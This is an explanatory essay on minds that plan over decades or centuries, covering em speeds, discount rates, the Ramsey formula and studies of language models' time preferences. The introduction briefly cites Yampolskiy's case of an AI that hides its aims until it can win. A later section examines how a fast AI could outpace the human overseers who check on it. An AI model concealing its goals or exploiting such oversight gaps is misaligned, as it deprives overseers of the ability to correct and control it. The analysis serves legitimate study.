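# Minds that plan over decades or centuries, and the difficulty of cooperating with them

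## What it means for a mind to work on a long timescale

A mind works on a long timescale when it weighs outcomes, plans or acts over decades or centuries. It could be an AI whose goal lies a hundred years off, or a human brain copied into a computer and run slowly. In a looser sense, it could be an institution, such as a foundation or a church, that continues after its founders have died. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have asked how such a mind would value the future, what it would gain by being patient, and whether people, who live about eighty years, could bargain with it or control it.

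Nobody has observed a mind of this kind. Long-lived institutions exist, but ordinary people do the thinking in them. Current AI systems are fast, and no one has watched one pursue a goal for even a decade. Claims about such minds therefore rest on economic theory, the history of institutions, and experiments with AI systems on short tasks.

Nineteenth-century psychologists imagined creatures that took in a thousandth as many sensations per second as people do and lived a thousand times as long. The modern discussion starts largely from brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer models that copy the signals in a particular person's brain closely enough to think as that person does. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson worked out the economy of a society of ems. Because ems could run at very different speeds, he had to ask what would decide the speed of each. *Sharing the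 World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) extended the discussion from copied brains to digital minds of every design. In AI safety, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes a darker case, an AI that hides its aims and waits until it is strong enough to win.

### Four properties that come apart

People who call a mind "long-term" tend to conflate four properties. An agent's horizon is how far into the future outcomes still matter to its choices. Its thinking speed is how much thinking it completes per unit of calendar time. Its lifespan is how long it exists, and its decision interval is the calendar time between its moves. None of these determines the others. The figures below are illustrative, not measured.

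| Case | Horizon | Thinking speed | Lifespan | Decision interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with a century-long goal | 100 years | 1,000 times human | Unknown; its operator could delete it tomorrow | A second or less |
| Emulated brain at a thousandth of human speed | Possibly one week as it experiences weeks, or 19 calendar years | 1/1,000 of human | Tens of thousands of years, if the hardware lasts | 17 minutes for what takes a person a second |
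| Charitable foundation | Often indefinite, by charter | That of its trustees | No fixed end | Three months, if the board meets quarterly |
| Person who plants oaks | A century or more | Human | About 80 years | Seconds to hours |

The oak planter is unusual only in how far ahead she plans. She thinks at human speed and makes decisions all day, yet she spends an afternoon planting trees that won't be worth felling until after she dies. The slow emulation is nearly her opposite. It does under nine hours of thinking per calendar year, so a life of eighty felt years would take 80,000 calendar years, but it may care about nothing beyond the next felt week. That week lasts nineteen calendar years, so an observer could easily mistake the emulation's slowness for patience.

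A foundation outlives its trustees, but they do all its thinking at human speed, and each may serve for only five or ten years. The AI in the table can take a thousand steps a minute while working toward a date in the 2120s. Planning that far ahead doesn't make it slow or guarantee that it will still exist when the date arrives.

How much thought a mind puts into each move depends on how fast it thinks and how long it waits between moves. If both move once a week, an AI running at a thousand times human speed does nineteen years' worth of human thinking between moves, while an emulation running at a thousandth of human speed does ten minutes' worth. The two would look alike from outside because they move equally often.

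### Discount rates, discount factors and hazard rates

Economists describe how an agent values the future by its discount rate, written ρ: the yearly rate at which the agent's weight on future outcomes falls. If the rate is constant and an outcome today has weight 1, an outcome t years away has the weight

w(t) = e^(−ρt).

The weight falls to one half when t = (ln 2)/ρ, or about 0.693/ρ.

| Discount rate | Weight falls to half after | Weight at 100 years | Weight at 500 years |
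|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 0.05 | 0.0000003 |
| 1% | 69 years | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 0.90 | 0.61 |

The decline is smooth, so an agent's horizon has no exact cutoff. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an outcome a century away counts for about a twentieth of the same outcome today, so the agent will still accept a loss now if the benefit then is more than about twenty times as large. At 500 years, hardly any benefit is large enough. Small differences in the rate matter little over a decade but enormously over centuries. The formula describes how an agent discounts later outcomes, but it doesn't settle the old dispute over whether the agent has any good reason to discount an outcome merely because it comes late.

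The discount factor, written δ, expresses the same attitude per period instead of per year. It is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to the next period relative to the present one, and for a period of Δ years it equals e^(−ρΔ). An agent with a discount rate of 3% has a discount factor of 0.97 for yearly periods, 0.9999 for daily ones and 0.74 for decades. A higher discount factor means more patience, but two agents' factors can be compared only over periods of the same length. An agent that moves daily will look more patient from one round to the next than an agent that moves once a decade, even if both care equally about the year 2100.

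These rates are measured in calendar time, but a digital mind might discount by its own felt time instead. Suppose an emulation keeps a human habit of discounting at 3% per felt year. If it ran at a thousand times human speed, the weight it gives the future would halve with every eight calendar days of delay. At a thousandth of human speed, the halving would take 23,000 years. Anders Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, gives a further reason to expect fast minds to have short calendar horizons, because rapid change brings more uncertainty and faster discounting, which puts slow projects such as infrastructure or the settlement of other planets out of reach. Nobody knows whether a digital mind would discount by calendar time or felt time. If it used felt time, the same psychology could make it reckless or almost perfectly patient, depending only on its hardware.

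A hazard rate, unlike a discount rate, is the chance per year that an agent, a partner or an agreement ceases to exist. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht). If an agent values future outcomes only if it is there to enjoy them, h is added to its discount rate ρ, and its weight on the future becomes e^(−(ρ+h)t). With a discount rate of 0.1% and a hazard rate of 2%, that weight halves after 33 years, compared with 693 years under the discount rate alone. The oak planter's own hazard rate does not reduce the weight she gives the future, because her aim does not require her presence. Her plan is instead subject to the hazard rate of the trees, which fire, disease or a later owner may destroy.

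### Emulated minds at different speeds

Hanson's ems are the most detailed case of minds that differ in speed. He calls an em that runs at a thousand times human speed a kilo-em, and one that runs at a thousandth of human speed a milli-em. He argues that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, probably up to at least a million times faster or slower than human speed.

A brain uses a vast number of slow cells working in parallel, while computer circuits, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, run at clock speeds millions of times higher than the firing rates of neurons. One processor can therefore simulate many cells in turn. To double the speed of an emulated brain, or em, an engineer doubles the number of processors and gives each half as many cells to simulate. This method stops working near the limits of the technology, where each further gain in speed costs more than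 the last. On this basis Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think thousands, perhaps millions, of times faster than people.

That is an extrapolation from components. In 2021 a supercomputer ran a simplified network the size of the human cerebellum, with roughly 68 billion neurons, about 600 times slower than a real cerebellum. The first emulations might be slow because running them fast would be too expensive.

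At the slow end, memory sets the limit. Katja Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains the reasoning, which Hanson had asked her to help put numbers on for his book. A fast em and a slow em need about the same memory to hold the contents of a brain, and only the computing bill depends on speed. Write m for the cost of memory, c for the cost of computing at human speed and s for speed as a multiple of the human rate:

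cost = m + c·s.

At human speed the memory cost m is negligible, so halving the speed saves almost half the total cost. At speed s = m/c, memory and computing cost the same, and halving the speed saves a quarter. At a tenth of that speed, halving it saves less than 5%. Slowing a mind much below m/c therefore saves little, so m/c is roughly the slowest speed at which anyone would bother to run one.

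Grace reports that Hanson used estimates of the brain's memory and computing to put this slowest speed between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of the human rate, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. A mind running at the middle estimate would experience a thousand calendar years as about three seconds, and would have experienced a little over a year since the beginning of the universe. At the ends of the range, it would have experienced about an hour or about 14,000 years since then (Grace gives a thousand years for the upper figure, which does not fit her range). The estimate spans a factor of a hundred million because the figures for the brain are so uncertain, and it assumes that the price of memory relative to computing will stay about the same. Hanson notes in his blog post *The Ghosts Of Em* that this ratio had changed little over four decades, which supports the assumption.

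Hanson expects most working ems to be kilo-ems, which run about a thousand times faster than humans. The economy he describes doubles every few weeks, and jobs change with it. A kilo-em could fit a career of fifty subjective years into about eighteen calendar days, but a slower em's job would disappear before its career was over. Managers would run even faster than kilo-ems, because a faster em can coordinate more tasks by keeping several parts of a project in one mind instead of explaining them to another. In one of Hanson's illustrations, a single boss running about 21 times as fast as the workers coordinates 64 teams of four, so the firm needs several fewer layers of management.

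Even if thought costs the same per unit at any speed, there are reasons for workers not to run as fast as their boss. Signals take time to travel, so kilo-ems must be within fifteen kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without noticeable delay, and faster ems must be closer still, in expensive city centres. Slow ems can also do their tasks better because each has fewer of them. Ems that handle physical machinery gain little from thinking much faster than the machinery moves. Hanson therefore expects speeds to cluster into a few classes, each about eight times faster than the one below, with faster ems having higher status.

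Hanson argues that minds grow inflexible with experience, so after a few subjective centuries an em (an emulated human mind) can no longer compete with younger ones. It can then retire at a very low speed for very little money. But a slower em experiences less time before a war or collapse could shut it down, because those risks depend on calendar time. If the civilisation that keeps the machines running has a 1% chance of ending each year, it lasts a century on average. An em running at a thousand times human speed can then expect 100,000 subjective years, while one running at a thousandth of human speed can expect about five weeks. Hanson suggests that the whole era of ems might last only a year or two of calendar time, which the slower em would experience as less than a day.

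*The Ghosts Of Em* compares these slow retirees to ghosts. They have less awareness, wealth and influence than working ems, and they respond late. Hanson thinks it is usually wise to ignore them. On this account, slowness is mostly a weakness. A slow mind spreads the same amount of thinking over more calendar years, but others act many times before it can respond, and it needs their protection in the meantime.

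All this depends on Hanson's premises, which include competitive markets with little regulation, and emulations that arrive while other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability. The AI systems of 2026 make the second premise hard to believe. The cost argument depends less on these premises than the social forecast does, because any software mind needs memory to exist and computing to think.

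Some philosophers also attach moral weight to speed. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so a fast mind experiences more in a year. Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, replies that we know of no account of felt duration on which it plausibly matters in itself for how well a life goes. The dispute affects what people might owe to such minds, but not what the minds could plan, which depends on how much thinking they complete.

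### When a process outruns its supervisor

People who deal with a fast mind are like the slow em among kilo-ems. Sandberg analyses the general case, in which computing speeds up but the people or systems meant to control it do not.

He starts from control theory, the engineering study of how a regulator keeps a system on course. A regulator observes the system, works out a correction and applies it. If this takes too long, the correction fits a state that has already passed. For example, a helmsman who turns too late overshoots, then turns back too late, and the boat swings from side to side. With a still longer lag, the regulator loses track of the system, and its corrections can do more harm than good. Only the regulator's speed relative to the system matters, so running both ten times faster would change nothing.

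Sandberg applies this to empires. A capital cannot hold a province if its army arrives after the rebels have entrenched themselves, which is why empires gave local governors the power to act on their own. The overseers of an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a human would have a similar problem. If they checked on it once a day, it would do 2.7 years' worth of human thinking between checks.

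Control can fail even when someone is monitoring each part of a system. Trading programs may all work as designed and still cause a crash within milliseconds, before any human trader can react. Parts of a system can also lose synchronization and fail to act together when they need to. Sandberg calls these "cybernetic gaps", between a process and its controls, and distinguishes them from "ethical gaps", between a process and the human deliberation that ought to set its goals. Nuclear missiles are an example of an ethical gap. A missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which is just enough time for a telephone call, and about five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi.

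One remedy is to automate the supervision. Stock exchanges do this with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices or volumes pass a set limit. These work at machine speed, but they stop only events that somebody described in advance, and Sandberg warns that they can create a false sense of security about everything else. Automated supervision also raises the question of who supervises the machine. Another remedy is to slow the process down. Regulators can impose delays on trading, although firms that profit from speed have reason to resist.

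A third possibility is to arrange supervision in layers. Societies already have constitutions that change slowly, with laws, policies and customs beneath them that change faster. Each layer can check the one below as long as their speeds are not too far apart. Sandberg suggests that a disconnect between layers contributed to the financial crisis, when regulators did not understand the new financial instruments. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects the same problem on a larger scale, as AI-driven change forces decisions far faster than human institutions were designed to make them.

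Bostrom and Shulman consider what a human would live through if wars, revolutions and expropriations stayed as frequent as they have been historically, but in the time that digital minds experience. If those minds ran at a thousand times human speed and had one upheaval per subjective century, humans would see an upheaval about every five weeks, or some 800 in a life of eighty years. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require an extraordinarily stable peace. Their conclusion assumes that upheavals speed up with thinking, which is doubtful for those that depend on harvests, shipping or building weapons.

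A regulator that becomes fast enough can suddenly control what it could not before, and Sandberg notes that computing has greatly increased the power of states to watch their citizens. A fast AI could follow human affairs far more closely than people could follow the AI's.

Thinking faster would not let an AI speed up the world around it. Sandberg points out that a decision cannot be made before the information it depends on arrives, and that large physical objects respond slowly however fast their controller thinks. An AI that wanted to know how an oak wood would fare over a century could run many forecasts in an afternoon, but it would have to wait to see how the trees did to find out which forecast was right.

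## How a mind weighs the distant future against the present

Whether a mind would plant an oak wood depends on how much weight it gives to a result a century away. People have three main reasons for giving such a result less weight than one today. They may simply prefer sooner to later, which economists call pure time preference. They may doubt that they or the result will still exist by then. Or they may expect people in the future to be richer, so that an extra pound would do less good then than now. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares decisions about waiting across biology, psychology, economics and machine learning, and traces discounting to much the same sources: impatience, the risk of never collecting the reward, and changes in the standard of value during the wait, such as those in a growing economy.

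### The Ramsey formula

In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how much a nation ought to save. Economists still use a formula from that work to discount goods such as money, food and housing:

r = ρ + ηg.

Here r is the yearly rate at which an extra unit of goods loses value the later it is delivered. The discount rate ρ applies to how well people's lives go rather than to their goods, and in this formula it stands for pure time preference alone. The yearly growth of consumption, meaning what people have to use and spend, is g. The symbol η (eta) measures how quickly extra goods lose value as people get richer. When consumption rises by 1%, the value of one more unit falls by about η%. If η is 1, a pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

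With a pure time preference of 1%, an η of 1.5 and growth of 2% a year, the discount rate is r = 1% + 1.5 × 2% = 4%. After a century, consumption has grown about 7.4-fold, which by itself cuts the value of an extra pound to 5% of what it is now. Pure time preference lowers that to 1.8%, so a benefit of £1 million a century away is worth about £18,000 today. Without pure time preference, it would still be worth only about £50,000, because growth accounts for three of the four percentage points in the discount rate.

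The formula leaves out the chance that the goods never arrive. With a constant hazard rate h, it becomes r = ρ + h + ηg.

The growth term also depends on a forecast. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, notes that the term uses time as a proxy for people getting richer, and argues that a discount rate is misleading over the long and uncertain horizons of climate policy. If a warmer climate left some people poorer than their ancestors, g would be negative for them, and a sack of grain would do more good then than now. A mind with good forecasts could instead estimate directly how rich the recipients will be.

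### Which reasons survive a very long life

A mind with a 0.01% chance of dying each year has a 99% chance of surviving the next century, so the risk of its own death gives it almost no reason to discount the future. Its plans could still fail if they depend on borrowers who may default or governments that may fall, for example.

Whether a mind keeps the growth term, ηg, in its discount rate depends on what it wants. A mind that gets less from each extra unit of goods, as people do, has the usual reason to care less about goods it will receive when it is richer. If it grows rich by saving, its own growth rate, g, may be higher than anyone else's. But a mind that wants as many copies of something as possible, and values the millionth as much as the first, has an η of zero, so growth gives it no reason to discount.

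Pure time preference is the hardest to predict. A much longer life would not necessarily make a mind more patient. Tannira and Bettencourt report that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than the rates researchers observe in people and animals. Most human impatience must therefore have other causes, and an emulated brain could keep that impatience even if it lived for ten thousand years. In reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by trial and reward, engineers choose a discount factor mostly for computational convenience, regardless of how long the system will last. The trained system need not show the same patience in its later choices.

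### A choice on which a person and a patient mind disagree

Suppose a person discounts outcomes at 3% a year and a long-lived mind discounts them at 0.1%. Each can fund only one project. A hospital ward would save 100 lives this year, while a sea wall would save 500 lives in a hundred years.

A person and a long-planning mind must each choose between building a ward that saves 100 lives now and a wall that saves 500 lives later. The person gives the later lives a weight of about 5%, counts them as 25, and builds the ward. The mind gives them a weight of about 90%, counts them as 452, and builds the wall. They would disagree over any wall that saved between about 111 and 2,000 lives. If the wall saved fewer, both would choose the ward, and if it saved more, both would choose the wall.

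Their discount rates make no difference to many other questions. If two projects pay off in the same year, discounting reduces both payoffs by the same proportion. If one project does at least as well as another in every year, and better in some, it ranks higher at any rate that gives every year some weight. The person and the mind could therefore agree on which of two equally expensive sea walls was better while disagreeing about whether to build either.

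### The case against pure time preference

Ramsey thought ρ should be zero. He called it ethically indefensible to discount later enjoyments merely because they are later, and blamed the habit on weak imagination.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a death matters no less because it happens in a thousand years, just as it matters no less because it happens a thousand miles away. Discounting future harms by even a small percentage each year has extreme results over long periods. A ruler in 1326 who discounted at 3% a year would have counted a billion deaths in 2026 as about as serious as one death in his own time. Parfit accepted that later benefits are often less certain, or go to richer people. But he wanted those reasons counted only where they apply, not built into a yearly discount, because none of them grows steadily over time.

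The Ramsey formula also rests on many moral assumptions. *Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves, 2017) examines its foundations by placing the standard approach within broader ethical theory. The formula suits someone who wants to maximize the sum of everyone's wellbeing. It has no term for a special duty to one's own children, or for fairness that matters apart from the total.

One defence of discounting the distant future is that people may care more about those close to them, and their great-great-grandchildren are not close. Parfit replied that such partiality might excuse giving distant strangers fewer benefits, but hardly excuses doing them serious harm. A very long-lived mind may itself be the distant beneficiary, so it would need a different defence. Parfit also thought a person could reasonably care less about a future self who shares few of their memories and intentions. A mind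 might care less about itself in ten thousand years for that reason, but its concern would then fall only as those connections weakened. If it remembered everything and kept its character, this argument would give it no reason to discount.

Another defence of a positive ρ, made by the economist Kenneth Arrow, is that if ρ is zero and investment earns a return, people alive now may have to give up a very large share of their income for everyone who comes later. Opponents answer that this demand is excessive because it requires any sacrifice that increases the total, and that we should instead limit what morality can demand. I find that answer only partly convincing. A limit on sacrifice protects the present without treating later lives as less important, but it leaves open where the limit should fall.

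*We must discount, but how much?*, from Shaping Tomorrow's World, quotes a more practical objection, that the world might not survive long if military strategists used a discount rate of zero. Such a strategist might start a war today over a threat two centuries away. But a zero rate also gives full weight to all the later harm the war would do, and a forecast for 2226 deserves little confidence, so the danger comes from being both patient and overconfident.

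Specialists remain divided on pure time preference. Shaping Tomorrow's World reports a survey of 200 experts by Moritz Drupp and colleagues, whose answers were close to a 65% chance of zero and a 35% chance of 3.15%. The disagreement has large practical effects because appraisals of long-term policy are, as Nesje, Freeman and colleagues put it, notoriously sensitive to the weight on the future. But we can infer little from it about what a machine would do. Parfit's argument is about what someone who cares about everyone's welfare ought to do, and a machine could represent every step of it correctly and still discount at 3%.

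### The cake that is always better tomorrow

A mind that doesn't discount the future faces a different difficulty if the future has no end. For example, an immortal might have a cake that gets slightly better every day it goes uneaten. Without discounting, eating a better cake tomorrow is always preferable to eating it today, so the immortal waits every day and never eats it. This is the worst possible result, even though each decision to wait looks right.

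Tannira and Bettencourt's general rule shows when waiting should stop. An agent should wait while the reward is growing faster, in percentage terms, than the agent discounts it, and collect when the two rates become equal. Suppose the cake starts from nothing and grows by one slice a year. After t years, its yearly growth rate is 1/t, so the best time to eat it is

t = 1/ρ.

Suppose a mind can eat a cake only once, and the cake starts from nothing and grows by the same amount each year. If the mind discounts the future at 3% a year, it should eat the cake in year 33. At 0.1% it should wait until year 1,000, and at zero it should wait forever. If there is also a 2% chance each year of losing the cake, the mind that discounts at 0.1% should eat it in about year 48.

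A positive discount rate doesn't always keep an agent from waiting forever. If the cake grows by 2% every year without end, an agent that discounts at 1% will still keep waiting. Discounting also creates another problem, because an agent will keep postponing any loss that grows more slowly than its discount rate. Tannira and Bettencourt give runaway debt as an example.

The same trouble arises when a cake never improves but the immortal can divide it over any number of days. Suppose a slice of size x gives √x units of enjoyment, so that each extra mouthful in a day adds less than the one before. Dividing one cake equally over n days then gives √n units in total, so a hundred days give ten times as much enjoyment as one. More days are always better, but spreading the cake over endless days leaves nothing to eat on any of them, so no plan is best. With a positive discount rate ρ, the best plan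 is to eat a share of the remaining cake equal to ρ/η each year. For this square-root rule η is 0.5, so the share is 6% at a discount rate of 3% and 0.2% at 0.1%.

Total value can't be used to rank endless futures like these, because one good day a year and 300 good days a year both add up to infinity. Some economists instead compare running totals, and call one future better if its total eventually moves ahead and stays there. This method ranks 300 good days a year above one, but it gives an immortal no best date to eat a cake that keeps improving, because every later date ranks above every earlier one.

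In practice, any mind faces some hazard, which gives it a reason to stop waiting, but this reason is weak for a very safe mind. With a hazard of 0.01% a year and no other discounting, the best time to eat a cake that grows by one slice a year is year 10,000. Until then, the mind's neighbours couldn't tell it apart from one that would never eat.

### When the right rate is uncertain

A mind may not know which discount rate to use. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that this uncertainty makes the effective rate fall as the mind looks further ahead, because it has to average the weights that the possible rates give to a future benefit, and high rates soon contribute almost nothing to that average. If the mind gives even odds to annual rates of 1% and 7%, its effective annual rate is about 3.9% over one year and 1.7% over a century.

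| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Effective yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.932 | 0.961 | 3.96% |
| 50 | 0.607 | 0.030 | 0.318 | 2.29% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.0009 | 0.184 | 1.69% |
| 200 | 0.135 | 0.0000008 | 0.068 | 1.35% |

Over one year, the effective rate is close to the simple average of 4%. After 200 years, nearly all the remaining weight comes from the possibility that 1% is right. A mind that used 4% throughout would give an outcome 200 years away about 1/200 of the weight shown in the table.

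The expert survey gives a more extreme case. A mind that treated the experts' answers as probabilities would give an outcome a century away a weight of 0.67, equivalent to a constant discount rate of 0.4% a year. The weight would never fall below 0.65 at any distance, because the mind gives a 65% chance to a rate of zero, so over centuries a mind only two-thirds convinced by Ramsey would behave much as if it were fully convinced.

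This result holds only if the uncertainty persists. If chance picked 1% or 7% afresh every year, the high and low years would average out and the effective rate would stay near 4%. When the unknown rate is the return on investments, a second calculation gives a conflicting answer. If we average what a pound invested today might be worth in 200 years, the 7% case accounts for most of the total, and the effective rate rises to about 6.65%. Weitzman and another economist, Christian Gollier, reconciled the two calculations by allowing for how much an extra pound would be worth in the rich future and in the poor one. They found that, with persistent uncertainty, the effective rate again falls towards the lowest possible rate.

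Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, found a similar pattern for the chance of losing a reward. As Said (2018) explains in *Hyperbolic discounting*, a known, constant hazard rate makes the reward's value fall exponentially with delay. But suppose the agent knows only that the rate is fixed and averages k, with low rates likelier than high ones according to an exponential distribution. Averaging over the possible rates gives

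w(t) = 1/(1 + kt),

which is called a hyperbolic curve. With a known hazard of 2% a year, the weight at 500 years is 0.00005. If 2% is only the average of the possible rates, the weight is 0.09. A reward that has lasted for centuries was probably never in much danger, so its expected hazard falls as it survives.

A new kind of mind would have no track record for estimating its hazard rate, the chance per year that something prevents it from receiving a future reward. By Sozou's reasoning, the mind should therefore give the far future more weight than its average hazard rate suggests. A discount rate that falls with delay can also lead an agent to reverse its plans as their dates approach, depending on whether it learns about the hazard as it waits.

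### Measured time preferences of language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how language models value money now against money later. They had models choose between $1,000 now and sums from $500 to $30,000 after delays of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model treated as equal to $1,000 now, then plotted how the value of money fell with delay. A hyperbolic curve fitted the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, while an exponential one fitted poorly. The hyperbolic curve generally fitted larger models' answers better than smaller models', although the main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

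Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models they tested place considerable weight on the future, but the hyperbolic shape of the discount curve can't establish that, because such a curve can be steep or shallow depending on the parameter k. The shape also doesn't show why the models discount this way. People discount roughly hyperbolically too, so a model could produce the same curve by imitating human text.

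Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, asked 16 models to choose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The yearly interest rates that best matched the answers ran from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most models chose consistently, and newer ones tended to be more consistent. Changing the user's name made little difference. When told which interest rate to apply, the 15 models tested this way chose correctly at least 94% of the time.

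Those rates may reflect returns on money more than impatience. Choices about money concern r in the Ramsey formula, and a competent adviser would compare the offer with what $100 could earn elsewhere. A model with no pure time preference could therefore answer as if it discounted at 5%. Fish and colleagues leave open whether the numbers apply in other contexts.

Other questionnaires give different figures. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a set of 27 money choices that psychologists also give to people. The models discounted future rewards three to eight times less steeply than human subjects did. On the usual daily scale for this questionnaire, a reward lost half its value after roughly eight to twenty months for the models, compared with about eleven weeks for people. At the 5% a year typical of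 Fish and colleagues' results, a reward takes fourteen years to lose half its value. The two studies tested different models, which may explain part of the gap. Reasoning step by step made one small model less patient and a somewhat larger one more patient.

Some models don't choose coherently enough to have a discount rate. In *Temporal Preference Concepts*, the main test model had to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years. Only the smaller sum could arrive in time, yet the model picked the larger one about half the time, depending mostly on the order of the options. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95% of the time. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that most models it tested did not reliably become more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grew or the delay shortened.

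Instructions can also change the answers. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) offered 12 models a choice between about 20 cents sooner or later, and told them to be future-oriented in some trials and present-oriented in others. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini shifted strongly in the instructed direction, and GPT-4o sometimes shifted the opposite way. The two responsive models were also more willing to wait when told to act as a finance minister, and less willing when told to imagine a disaster. Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed a model's preference without new instructions by adding a signal to its internal activity, which roughly tripled the odds of a long-term answer.

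All these experiments record only what models say they would choose. Mazeika and colleagues did check whether stated preferences predicted free-form answers, for instance by asking which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-ranked option just over 60% of the time. That is some evidence of consistency, but the free-form answers were also statements rather than actions, and the test didn't examine delay.

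How well stated preferences match choices in context also depends on the method. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found a much closer match when models could express indifference in the abstract questions. When they could express indifference in the concrete scenarios, many kept choosing a neutral answer, and the correlation disappeared or became negative. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences, including a tendency to choose shorter versions of tedious tasks. The experiment did not measure time preference, but a similar one could, by making a model give up something now to get more later.

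*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) adapts the marshmallow experiments, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for two, and tracks how long a model holds out, in one-minute steps. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a discount factor from a model's actions while allowing for limited planning. This allowance matters because a model that overlooks a distant consequence may act the same as one that foresees it but gives it no weight, though better planning would change only the first model's choice.

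## How far ahead it pays to plan

A mind's discount rate determines how much it cares about the year 2126, but it may not understand the world well enough to know which of today's actions would improve that year. Its planning horizon, as distinct from its horizon, is how far ahead it works out the consequences of an action before choosing. The oak planter has a horizon of a century, but she may plan no further than testing the soil and fencing out the deer.

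Looking further ahead eventually stops helping, even with perfect foresight. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) examines when to charge and discharge a battery as electricity prices change. It defines the effective planning horizon as the look-ahead beyond which more information about the future no longer raises profit. An owner who knows next month's prices may do no better today than one who knows only this week's, because the battery will have filled and emptied several times by then. When prices are uncertain, the best planning horizon can be even shorter, because planning further ahead means relying on bad forecasts.

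### How errors grow with distance

A planner usually predicts the distant future one step at a time, using each prediction as the starting point for the next. Suppose its model adds a fresh error ε at every step, and the world multiplies any error already present by L. After k steps the total error is

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

If L is below 1, old errors fade. With an ε of 0.1% and an L of 0.9, the total error never exceeds 1%. A room with a thermostat behaves like this, because a wrong guess about the morning's temperature hardly affects the forecast for the evening. If L is 1, the errors add up to 10% after 100 steps. If L is 1.1, they reach 10% after about 25 steps, and the forecast is worthless long before step 100.

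When L is above 1, better models help surprisingly little. A model with a tenth of the error per step reaches 10% error after 48 steps instead of 25, and each further tenfold improvement adds only about 24 steps. If each step is a year, a forecast that stays within 10% for a century needs a model about 1,400 times as accurate as the one that reaches 10% error after 25 years.

Errors also grow at different rates in different parts of the same problem. The agents in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) estimated how much error their model would build up around each situation, and planned further ahead where the model was reliable. They learned more efficiently than the agents used for comparison.

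Recent AI systems that plan with a "world model", a learned simulation of their surroundings, have the same limit. *HaM-World* (2026) tested different planning lengths on four simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a moving cart. The best results came from planning 6 to 14 steps ahead. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four tasks was 9% to 86% worse than at the system's usual six steps, and planning took three to five times as long. Short plans are enough for this system because it observes the real state after every move and plans again.

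A model that predicts the next step well may still plan badly. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained versions of one world model, and the version with the best one-step predictions was the worst at reaching a distant goal. Greater accuracy may have pushed the planner towards extreme moves. But the versions also differed in how much of the recent past they used, and three versions are too few to separate the two explanations.

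### Why a shorter plan can beat a longer one

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that an agent with an inaccurate model can do better by planning over a shorter period than it cares about. The paper uses a Markov decision process, a standard framework in which an agent moves between states, and each action brings a reward and sets the odds of the next state. The discount factor δ is how much the agent actually values a reward one step later, relative to the same reward now, and γ is the discount factor it uses when it plans. The planning horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so a γ of 0.9 gives a horizon of about 10 steps, and a γ of 0.99 gives about 100.

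The agent doesn't know the true odds, so it estimates them from n observations of each action in each state. It then adopts the policy, or rule for acting, that looks best in the estimated model. When γ is zero, only immediate rewards count, so the same policy normally looks best whatever the odds. As γ approaches 1, almost any policy could look best under some set of odds. An agent with little data and a long planning horizon is therefore likely to choose a policy that looks good only by luck.

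Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, the agent's loss compared with the best policy is no more than

R(δ − γ)/((1 − δ)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2SAN/p)/(2n)),

where R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of policies that could look best at that γ. The first term is the price of shortsightedness, which falls to zero when γ equals δ. The second is the price of an inaccurate model, which rises with γ and falls with more data. Extending the planning horizon from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the second term by at least 100. Because that term shrinks only with the square root of n, the agent would need at least 10,000 times as much data to cancel the increase. The formula is a ceiling on the loss, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

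To test the idea, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems, each with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. For each problem they created data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random moves each. They then planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99 and recorded which one led to the smallest loss in the true problem. The average best discount factor rose with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65. Agents with a true horizon of roughly 100 steps therefore did best, on average, by planning less than three steps ahead.

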